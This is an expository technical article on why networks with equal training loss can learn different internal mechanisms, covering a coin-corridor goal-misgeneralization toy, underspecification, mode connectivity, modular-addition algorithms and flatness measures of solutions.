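# Measuring which internal strategies gradient descent prefers among equally good solutions

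## Why equal training loss leaves the mechanism open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. In a large network, very many settings of the weights match the examples equally well. Two such settings can compute the same answers in different ways, and they can then give different answers on kinds of input that the examples did not contain. Researchers have proposed several quantities for comparing settings, such as how slowly the error rises when the weights change slightly, or how many bits it takes to write the setting down. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where people worry that a network that pursues a goal and one that follows a collection of habits could behave the same way throughout training.

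A *solution* is a setting of the weights that reaches low error on the training examples. Its *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces its outputs.

### A corridor with a coin at the right end

An agent and a coin are in different cells of a ten-cell corridor, and at every step a network chooses whether the agent moves left or right. In training the coin is always in the tenth cell, so the rules "move right" and "go to the coin" both fit perfectly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a one-dimensional world like this as a simplified version of a video game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where agents kept running to the right after the experimenters moved the coin.

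A network with two weights, $w$ and $b$, is enough to play the game. Its input $s$ is $+k$ when the coin is to the agent's right and $-k$ when it is to the left, where $k$ is a positive number that the designer picks. The network computes the score $ws + b$, and the agent moves right if the score is positive and left if it is negative.

The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Right is always the correct move here, so a standard choice of loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(wk+b)})$, which falls towards zero as the score grows. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient $\nabla L$, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights downhill: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a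 small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but makes the path noisy.

Every training example has $s = k$, so the network gets all of them right whenever $kw + b > 0$. Both rules meet this condition. The agent moves right wherever the coin is if $b > k|w|$, and it goes to the coin if $kw > |b|$. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a large enough number brings the loss of either solution arbitrarily close to zero, so a low loss is no reason to expect one over the other.

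Two weights with one condition is a small case of overparameterization, in which a network has more adjustable numbers than the data can determine. Real networks are far more overparameterized. Levine cites a 2017 result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each. For the 60,000 small color images of CIFAR-10, this is about 123,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Zhang's group replaced the labels of training images with random ones. Ordinary networks still fit the labels almost perfectly, even though there was no pattern to learn. With the true labels, the same networks fit the data and also did well on new images. Limits on what a network can express therefore cannot explain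 why training finds a good solution.

### What a held-out test can detect

The usual way to check a trained network is to measure its error on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. How much this test reveals depends on how two solutions differ, and there are three cases.

**Different weights, same function.** A hidden neuron with input weights $\mathbf{w}$, offset $b$ and output weights $\mathbf{a}$ adds $\mathbf{a}\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b)$ to the next layer, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that reordering the neurons does not change the sum. A layer of 64 neurons therefore has 64!, or about $10^{89}$, equivalent arrangements. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026)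 describes a continuous symmetry. If $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\sigma(z)$ for every positive $\alpha$, as holds for the common ReLU function $\max(0, z)$, then multiplying a neuron's $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ by $\alpha$ and dividing its $\mathbf{a}$ by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. No test on inputs can distinguish these copies, and there is no reason to want one that does. But a measure whose value changes under rescaling depends on something other than the function the network computes.

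In the corridor, two networks could give the same output for every possible input but use different mechanisms. One could compare the agent's position with the coin's, while the other could look up the right move in a stored table of all 90 pairs of distinct positions.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give a real pair of this kind. Their networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its color, so that one picture displays the network's behavior on all its inputs. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking favorites over many generations, and it draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture with fresh random weights and trained it by SGD to draw the same skull, which it did, to the point that the two pictures are effectively identical. Inside, the bred network has left-right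 symmetry from an early layer onwards. In the SGD network the symmetry appears only at the final output, after a patchwork of unrelated patterns. Changing one weight in the bred network might alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink; in the other it smears the picture. (The patchwork might have been an artifact of looking neuron by neuron, but the contrast persisted when they moved the weights in random directions.)

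The difference shows only when someone inspects the network's internals or changes its weights, so held-out tests and other tests on inputs can't detect it. Further training changes the weights, so the difference could still matter later. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same internal disorder, but this is a hypothesis, and the skull is a toy example.

**Two networks can learn different functions that agree on the training data.** A held-out test distinguishes some such pairs but not others. Suppose the agent never started in the fourth cell during training, and one network learned to move right everywhere except there. A held-out episode that starts in the fourth cell would reveal the difference. But "move right" and "go to the coin" both pass every held-out episode, because the coin is at the right end in those too.

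Networks with equal scores can compute different functions even on familiar inputs. Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, trained an image classifier several times from the same starting weights, changing only the optimizer (the variant of gradient descent). The error on held-out images was about 11% each time, yet any two of the networks disagreed on about 8% of the labels, so they were not copies of one another with the units reordered. Because their accuracies were nearly the same, finding this difference required comparing their labels image by image.

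Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so counting the brackets and checking the nesting gave the same answer. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same two kinds. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one. The results showed that many networks had been counting and others had been checking the nesting. A small third group judged the new strings by the first symbol alone. They cannot have used that rule on the earlier strings, where it fails too often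 to give 99% accuracy.

This happens in production-grade systems as well as toy problems. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained such systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying things as arbitrary as the random seed. The retrained copies performed the same on held-out data but differently on tests designed to probe specific behaviors. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many such predictors, and they note that a held-out test guarantees only average performance on future data from the training distribution.

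### Simplest, best at generalizing, most likely

Two solutions can differ in how simple they are, how well they generalize, and how likely training is to produce them. People often conflate these properties, but a measure of one may not measure the others.

"Generalizes" is ambiguous. It can mean doing well on new data of the same kind, which both corridor rules do perfectly. It can also mean doing well *out of distribution*, on kinds of input that training did not contain. If the coin is in the third cell and the agent starts in the seventh, only "go to the coin" collects it. But if the designer wanted the agent to reach the right end, "move right" is the rule that generalizes, and the training data doesn't show which goal the designer had.

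Whether "move right" is a simpler rule than "move towards the coin" depends on the language used to describe them. "Move right" looks simpler because it ignores the input, but the two rules are equally short in a language with a single symbol for "towards the coin". Sterkenburg and colleagues point out more generally that description length depends on the encoding, and that an encoding that makes a hypothesis short can always be replaced with one that makes it long. Parameter count is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. The family of curves $\sin \alpha x$ has only one parameter, but it can fit arbitrary labels on arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points.

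The inference from a solution's simplicity to good generalization is also weaker than it sounds. The theorems of classical learning theory concern the whole class of functions that a learning algorithm can return. If that class is limited enough, error on the training data is probably close to error on new data from the same source. This guarantee holds even if the class is made up entirely of complicated functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no corresponding theorem for the simplicity of an individual solution, and they argue that recent explanations of deep learning have replaced the theorem with an appeal to the word "simplicity".

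A preference for simple solutions can hurt performance out of distribution. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) discusses photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background usually matches the bird. Looking for water is an appealing shortcut that does well on similar photographs but poorly once the backgrounds stop matching. The feature that a learner with this preference relies on also depends on the amount of training data, not only on the task.

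### Inductive bias from the architecture and from the optimizer

*Inductive bias* is the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Sometimes the bias is a restriction. For example, a corridor network that receives only the agent's position cannot represent "go to the coin". More often it is a preference among solutions the network can represent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this preference a soft inductive bias and presents it as the unifying idea behind why overparameterized models generalize well.

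Part of the preference comes from the architecture and part from the optimizer, and the two-weight network is small enough to calculate both. To measure the architecture's part, we draw $w$ and $b$ independently from the same normal distribution centered on zero and keep only the pairs that fit the training data. When the coin is on the left, the share of the remaining networks that go to the coin is $1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(1/k)$, or about 70% for $k = 2$ and 30% for $k = 1/2$.

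Now run gradient descent. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is always $k$ times the slope with respect to $b$, so if both weights start at zero, $w = kb$ after every step, while $b$ keeps growing. With the coin on the left the score is $-kw + b = b(1 - k^2)$. For $k = 2$ this is negative and the agent goes to the coin every time. For $k = 1/2$ it is positive and the agent always moves right. Other starting weights add a constant to the score that the growth of $b$ eventually swamps. So the architecture leans 70 to 30, and gradient descent turns the lean into a certainty. (Levine notes that for linear policies the encoding of the input decides the matter, while for larger networks of finite width the corresponding question is open.)

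Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, made the same comparison on real networks. They sampled random weights until they had 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens, and trained 2,000 more by SGD. Average accuracy on new images was 82.8% for the random networks and 96.3% for the trained ones. An earlier study had found hardly any difference, which Peleg and Hein attributed to starting weights so large that SGD nearly stopped once the networks fit the data. Making the networks wider helped SGD and left random sampling mostly unaffected, so they attribute that benefit to the optimizer. Making them deeper hurt both about equally, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture.

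The balance shifts with more than sixteen training images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a sampling method from physics to estimate how well typical perfectly fitting networks perform when all weights are $+1$ or $-1$. With 30 training images of digits, typical perfectly fitting versions of their base network had 28.5% accuracy on new images, compared with 55.9% for versions trained by SGD. With 600 images, the accuracies were 75.0% and 81.7%. The gap shrank but did not close in any of the networks they tried. Theory also suggests that no single answer holds for all networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies a simplified model, matrix factorization, and finds a stark contrast between wide networks and deep ones.

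All of these comparisons measure accuracy on new data of the same kind, on which the two corridor rules would score equally well. Two other papers give evidence that the optimizer affects more than accuracy. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained a small network on three versions of a digit task in sequence. They compared SGD with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changes in one weight affect the slope for another. From the same starting point, the network trained with Shampoo developed lower-dimensional internal representations and forgot less of the earlier tasks. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, the choice of optimizer determines which near-optimal function training produces, even when the test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

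To predict which mechanism training finds, a measure must give the same value to a network and its reshuffled or rescaled copies, and different values to mechanisms that agree on every training example. It must be computable before anyone has seen the out-of-distribution behavior, and its ranking must match how often each mechanism emerges across many training runs with a particular architecture and optimizer. The two-weight network rules out some candidates. A correct ranking puts "go to the coin" first when $k = 2$ and "move right" first when $k = 1/2$, so any measure that ranks the two rules without considering how the network receives its input gets one of those cases wrong.

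## How to tell that two trained networks use different mechanisms

To find out whether training prefers one mechanism to another, we have to identify which one a trained network uses. The easiest way is to test the network on inputs for which the candidate rules give different answers. Other methods change something inside the network, measure the loss along a path from one network to another, or work out the computation neuron by neuron.

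### Inputs on which the rules disagree

If we put the coin to the agent's left in the corridor and the agent still moves right, it isn't following "go to the coin". If it moves left, it may be following that rule, or it may go left whenever the tenth cell is empty. Putting the coin in the seventh cell and the agent in the third would distinguish these two rules, but a more contrived rule would need another test. One input can therefore rule out a mechanism, but it can support one only against alternatives someone has thought of.

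Counting disagreements between two networks requires no candidate rules, but it doesn't show which rules the networks use. For example, any two of Im and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed on more than a third of the maximum number of labels their error rates allowed, which doesn't tell us what image features either one relies on. Counting disagreements also can't distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function, such as the comparison and the lookup table in the corridor, because they agree on every input.

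### Interventions on the input and on the network

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines similarity of mechanism in terms of behavior. The definition assumes that an image is generated by independent factors, such as the object's shape and the background. An intervention changes one factor and keeps the others fixed. A network is invariant to the intervention if its loss doesn't rise, and two networks are "mechanistically similar" if they are invariant to the same interventions. The result depends on which factors the researcher lists. The definition is also coarse, because two networks that ignore the background and use the shape count as similar even if they process the shape quite differently.

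To see finer differences, researchers intervene on the activations, which are the values a network computes on the way from input to output. They often begin with a probe, a simple formula that predicts some fact from the activations, such as which side the coin is on. Levine warns that a probe may find something that is only correlated with what the network uses. Researchers can test whether the network uses particular activations with activation patching. They run the network on one input, save some activations, write them into a run on another input, and see whether the output changes. In the corridor, they could copy activations from a run with the coin on the left into a run with the coin on the right. If the agent turns round, the network acts on those activations. But each patch tests only one guess about one set of activations, and the researcher has to come up with that guess first.

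### Paths of low loss between two solutions

Another approach compares the weights themselves. Take two solutions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and move from one to the other, measuring the loss on the way. The two solutions are *mode connected* along a path if the loss never rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The simplest path is the straight line $(1-t)\theta_1 + t\theta_2$, with $t$ going from 0 to 1, and when it has no barrier the solutions are linearly connected. A quadratic path bends towards a third setting of the weights:

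$$(1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta_{12} + t^2\theta_2.$$

Researchers find $\theta_{12}$ by training it so that the loss stays low along the whole curve.

Lubana and colleagues wanted to know whether such paths exist between networks with different mechanisms. They added a small box to the images of CIFAR-10, in a place that gave away the correct label. Networks trained with the box relied on it, and their accuracy fell sharply when the box moved to a random place. Networks trained without it were indifferent to the box. Quadratic paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network. Straight lines didn't, even after the researchers had reordered the neurons of one network to match the other. (The reordering matters because a network and its reshuffled copy can have a barrier between them while computing the same function.)

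With enough overparameterization, some continuous path of low loss connects any two solutions, and the mechanism can change along the way, so a curved path between two networks doesn't show that they share a mechanism. For straight lines, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a loss barrier remains between two networks after allowing for symmetries, the networks use different mechanisms by their definition. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments on larger networks. They also describe parallel work on language tasks, in which Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that networks without a straight path of low loss between them generalized differently.

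A loss barrier between two networks is evidence that they use different mechanisms, but the lack of a barrier is not evidence that they use the same one. In the corridor network, the weights that fit the training examples, those with $kw + b > 0$, fill a half-plane, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Because the loss is convex, there is no barrier on that line. "Move right" and "go to the coin" are therefore linearly connected, even though they send the agent in opposite directions when the coin is on the left.

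The most practical result of this work concerns fine-tuning, or training a finished network further on new data. Lubana and colleagues took networks that had seen the box in 60% of their training images and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. With a medium step size, accuracy on images without a box was 75.7%. When the box stayed in place and the picture behind it was random, the networks still gave the label indicated by the box 83.4% of the time, so they had kept the old mechanism. The researchers then added two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier between the old weights and the new ones, and the other makes the internal representations of images with and without the box agree. The 83.4% fell to 8.75%, about chance for ten classes, and accuracy without a box was 74.1%. This supports a connection between barriers and mechanisms, although the second term directly targets reliance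 on the box and is responsible for part of the drop.

### Reverse-engineering addition modulo $p$

Researchers reverse-engineer a network to learn how it arrives at its answers, which none of these tests explains. The task they have studied most closely is addition modulo $p$, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 plus 3 is 1.

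Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this. The network first turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle, $(\cos \omega a, \sin \omega a)$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. With $k = 1$ the numbers are in order round the circle, as on a clock face. With $k = 5$, consecutive numbers are five places apart. Next the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

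$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b,$$
$$\sin \omega(a+b) = \sin \omega a \cos \omega b + \cos \omega a \sin \omega b.$$

Finally, it gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos \omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. This is the Fourier or "clock" algorithm. The multiplication comes from attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information from different input positions in proportions that depend on the input.

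Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens when the proportions are constant, so that attention can only add. They trained such networks with $p = 59$ and found a different procedure. The network puts the numbers on a circle as before but then takes the midpoint between the two points, which is

$$\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

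All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle, so the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". The factor $\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}$ can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the center. Absolute values remove the effect of this sign, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The final score is $|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}| \cos \omega(a+b-c)$.

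The extra factor weakens the pizza algorithm when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With $p = 59$ and $k = 1$, the factor for two numbers 29 apart is about 0.03, which leaves hardly any signal. With $k = 2$ it is almost 1 for the same pair, so a network can compensate by using several frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and the whole network's accuracy was 100%.

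The pizza and clock algorithms are both perfectly accurate in a complete network, so Zhong and colleagues used two other measures to tell them apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in each number's embedding. The pizza algorithm begins by adding the two embeddings, so the responses match, while in the clock algorithm the response to one embedding depends on the other. Their example pizza network scored 99.37% and their example clock network scored 33.36%. Distance irrelevance is the share of the variation in the correct answer's score that remains among pairs with the same difference $a - b$. It should be low for the pizza algorithm, whose extra factor depends on that difference. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network scored 0.85.

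Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the clock algorithm when it was mostly ordinary. The switch between the two was sharp, and in wider networks it happened at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. So which algorithm training usually produces depends on the architecture. These results only include networks whose embeddings formed circles, which were 34% of the successful runs with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

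In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two algorithms. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had published, and examined all first-layer neurons with the same frequency together rather than one at a time. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the inputs to those neurons, and the points formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. They found the same similarity across hundreds of networks that they trained themselves. They also prove that if each neuron adds one wave in $a$ to one wave in $b$, with the same distribution of shifts for both, then that layer can form a disc or a torus, which keeps the two angles separate, but not the clock's circle. The torus appeared in networks that received the two embeddings side by side.

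McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and describe clock and pizza as two versions of a single method. They liken this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine a number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer fits well with every frequency. Unlike in the theorem, a candidate can partly belong to a set, and the method works even when the modulus is prime.

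The argument is partly about which differences should count as separate mechanisms. Zhong's two example networks differ in how strongly their scores depend on $a - b$, regardless of what their first layers have in common. They could be counted as using one mechanism or two, depending on the level of description.

### Whether a network has only one mechanism

A mechanism is identifiable if only one explanation of the network meets fixed criteria for validity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on very small networks that compute Boolean functions, looking for logic circuits that explain them. Several circuits reproduced a network's behavior perfectly, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations. Even when an algorithm also had to predict the effects of interventions on activations, several algorithms passed with a perfect score, and a single algorithm could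 fit several different parts of the network.

A network with two hidden neurons shows how this can happen. Its inputs $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The hidden neurons compute $h_1 = \max(0, x+y)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x+y-1)$, and the network outputs "yes" if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is positive, which happens when exactly one input is 1. On one reading, $h_1$ stands for "at least one" and $h_2$ for "both", and the network computes "at least one but not both". On another, $h_1$ is the sum and $h_2$ is a carry, and the network adds modulo 2. Both readings correctly predict the output on all four inputs, and also after any hidden value is replaced with the same neuron's value on another input.

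The logical reading and the arithmetic reading (addition modulo 2) can predict different outputs on new kinds of input. Given 2 and 0, the network computes $2 - 2 = 0$ and outputs no. This agrees with addition modulo 2 but not with the logical reading, if any number above zero counts as true. Given 3 and 0, it computes $3 - 4 = -1$ and outputs no again, although 3 is odd, so the arithmetic reading fails as well. Both readings fit the familiar inputs, but neither reliably predicts the network's output on new ones.

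Interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), so they have no agreed standard for deciding whether two networks use different mechanisms. Comparisons can still be meaningful, but a claim that training prefers one mechanism over another has to specify the test used to tell them apart. If the purpose is to predict behavior out of distribution, the test should separate mechanisms that produce different behavior there.

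### Counting mechanisms over many random starts

Once there is a test that tells the mechanisms apart, the most direct way to measure a preference is to train many networks from different random starting weights and count how many end up with each mechanism. Li and colleagues did this with 270 transformers trained to judge bracket sequences.

In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) used algebra to construct perfect solutions to modular addition for networks with one hidden layer, then counted which of them training finds, at the finer scale of individual frequencies. In most trained networks, a separate group of four or six neurons handled each frequency, and about 95% of these groups matched the constructions. Four-neuron groups made up about 47% of the matching groups with modulus 23 and 83% with modulus 127. Other equally valid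 constructions never appeared.

One of the constructions is pure memorization, with a hidden neuron for every pair of numbers. For modulus 23 this takes $23^2 = 529$ neurons. Tian's main comparison used networks with only 512, so the absence of memorization there isn't evidence that gradient descent avoids it. But Tian also trained a network with 1,024 neurons, enough for memorization, and the groups still ended up with four or six neurons. The percentages come from only five random starts per modulus. With modulus 127 each network has 63 frequencies, so the five runs give about 315 groups in all, but groups in the same network influence one another and provide less information than 315 separate runs would.

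Suppose 30 out of 100 independently trained networks have mechanism A. The standard error of this share is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100}$, or about 4.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 21% to 39%. This interval is narrow enough to show that A is the less common of two mechanisms, but 100 runs are too few to detect small effects. If A appears in 50 of 100 runs with one optimizer and 60 of 100 with another, the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the optimizer may have made no difference. Halving the standard error requires four times as many runs.

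A sample of 100 runs can miss a rare mechanism entirely. A mechanism that arises in 3% of runs has a chance of $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, of never appearing in the sample, and one that arises in 1% of runs has a chance of about 37%. The test for a mechanism can also be wrong. If it wrongly reports a mechanism in 5% of the networks that don't use it, a mechanism that never occurs will seem to occur in about five of the 100 runs.

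This is too expensive for large models. If one training run costs $100 million, a hundred cost $10 billion, and the result holds only for that architecture, optimizer and dataset. The experiments on attention show how easily the answer can change with the architecture. Small models are affordable, but someone then has to argue that the preference stays the same in larger ones.

Counting also misses mechanisms that nobody has thought to look for. Before 2023, a researcher counting algorithms for modular addition would have listed the clock algorithm but not the pizza algorithm, and the torus algorithm came later still. An "other" category helps if the test can recognize a poor fit, but it may hold most of the runs, as with Zhong's non-circular networks.

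### What decides which frequencies a network learns

Researchers have also come closest to predicting the counts from theory for modular addition. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 512 hidden neurons and $p = 23$, for which there are 11 frequencies. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of all 11, but after training each neuron had a single frequency. They prove, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequency that comes to dominate is the one with the largest starting magnitude and the best alignment between the waves in the neuron's input and output weights. It grows exponentially faster than the rest. A single neuron's final frequency is therefore largely determined before training begins.

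A second paper by He, Wang and colleagues, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), extends the result from modular addition to all finite groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, such as the symmetries of a square. Its irreducible representations are building blocks that correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. Each neuron settles on one irreducible representation (together with its mirror image) with probability one. If the order of combination doesn't matter, as in addition, all the nontrivial irreducible representations are equally likely.

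Many real networks lack some frequencies, although a wide network would contain all of them if each neuron were equally likely to learn any frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learn all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies for modulus $n$. When they added another layer, or let the networks learn their own embeddings, the networks learned only a handful of frequencies, a number that grows with the logarithm of $n$. They prove that about $\log n$ random frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, but they say they don't know why the number drops. Some frequencies can also be more likely than others. With modulus 66, all their architectures favored frequencies that divide the modulus. The input code matters too. The experiments in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) set the strength of each representation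 in the input so that networks learned the representations one after another.

The general question is which representations training selects for a given group, and with what probability, when the network has a fixed width and large weights are penalized. Levine lists this as an open problem.

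## Flatness: how fast the loss rises around a solution

Counting mechanisms over many training runs takes a lot of compute, so researchers want a measure they can compute from one trained network to predict the counts. The oldest candidate is *flatness*, or how slowly the loss rises when the weights move away from a solution. Its opposite is *sharpness*. People have claimed that SGD tends to find flat solutions, and that flat solutions are simpler and do better on new data. Either claim could be true without the other, and even if both are true, flatness might not distinguish two mechanisms.

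### Eigenvalue, trace and worst case

The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. To compare two solutions, we have to reduce each solution's eigenvalues to one number.

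The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}\,H$, is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it reflects the average curvature across directions. If every weight moves independently by a random amount with variance $s^2$, the expected rise in the loss is $\frac{s^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\,H$. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of the solution, so it can be defined without derivatives. For small $\epsilon$ it is about $\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2/2$, so it gives mostly the same information as $\lambda_{\max}$. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) also divides this rise by one plus the loss at the solution, which changes nothing where that loss is zero.

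The trace can rank solutions differently from $\lambda_{\max}$, which can be anywhere from $\mathrm{Tr}\,H/d$ to $\mathrm{Tr}\,H$ in a network with $d$ weights. According to *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020), experiments on deep networks have found a large share of the eigenvalues at or near zero.

### Why flat solutions might be simple

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the original argument for flat solutions in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and again in a longer article, *Flat Minima* (1997). Suppose we want to send someone a trained network and can tolerate a slightly higher loss. If the solution is sharp, we have to send the weights to many digits, because small rounding errors would raise the loss too much, whereas a few digits are enough if it is flat. The flat network therefore has a shorter description, which by the minimum description length principle makes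 it less likely to have fitted the noise in the data.

To make this precise, they draw a box around the solution. Its half-width $\Delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ can move before the loss exceeds the tolerance, when the other weights can also move within the box. The description length is then $-\sum_i \log_2 \Delta_i$ bits. A weight that must be accurate to within 1/1024 takes ten bits, and one that must be accurate to within 1/8 takes three. The argument assumes that a good model of the true relation between inputs and outputs doesn't need every weight to be exact. If it did, a preference for flatness would steer training away from that relation.

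Hochreiter and Schmidhuber then built an algorithm that minimizes the error plus this description length. In one test, they trained networks on 200 noisy points to classify whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero. Because of the noise, the lowest achievable error rate was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten networks trained with the new algorithm from the same starting weights ended at most 0.25 points above it. The algorithm also switched off all but one hidden neuron, which received the relevant coordinate with a weight of 30 or −30. The output of a sigmoid neuron like this one barely changes when a weight that large changes, so saturating neurons is one way to reach a flat solution. The ordinary networks went on to fit the outliers, so in this test gradient descent didn't find the flat solution on its own.

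### One function with a sharpness of 2 or 100

Dinh and colleagues object that rescaling a network changes its flatness but not what it computes. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Wherever $ab = 1$, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

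with eigenvalues $0$ and $a^2 + b^2$. At $a = b = 1$ the top eigenvalue is 2. At $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ it is 100.01. The trace is the same as the top eigenvalue here, so it changes just as much. Within a distance of 0.1, the loss rises to at most 0.011 around $a = b = 1$ but to 0.50 around $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. Yet both networks return their input unchanged, and they will do equally well on any new data.

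Dinh and colleagues prove the general version for ReLU networks. Every solution with a nonzero Hessian has rescaled copies whose top eigenvalue and trace are as large as we like, and copies with high worst-case sharpness. So for any sharp solution that generalizes badly, there is an even sharper one that generalizes well. They also note that any smooth change of coordinates for the weights can reshape the loss surface in the same way, so a statement about flatness means little without specified coordinates.

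Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box has the same volume at both solutions in the two-weight example. If the loss may rise to 0.005, then $ab$ has to stay within 0.1 of 1. At $a = b = 1$, each weight can move by about 0.05. At $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$, $a$ can move by about 0.5 and $b$ by about 0.005. The description takes 8.6 bits either way, because $b$ needs exactly as many extra bits as $a$ saves. The two balance only because each layer has the same number of weights. If a hidden neuron has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, multiplying the incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing one by ten leaves the function unchanged but shortens its description by 329 bits. A code that used more bits for larger weights, as well as for more precise ones, would cancel the saving.

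Rescaling can make a solution arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how much it can flatten one. When $ab = 1$, $a^2 + b^2$ is at least 2. For a given architecture, the sharpness of the flattest copy is therefore a property of the function, and could be used to compare functions.

### Measures that rescaling leaves alone

Another reply is to build a measure that rescaling does not change. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies the curvature in a layer's weights by the squared size of those weights. For the weight $b$ above, this gives $b^2 \cdot \partial^2 L/\partial b^2 = b^2a^2$, which equals 1 at both points. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper solution.

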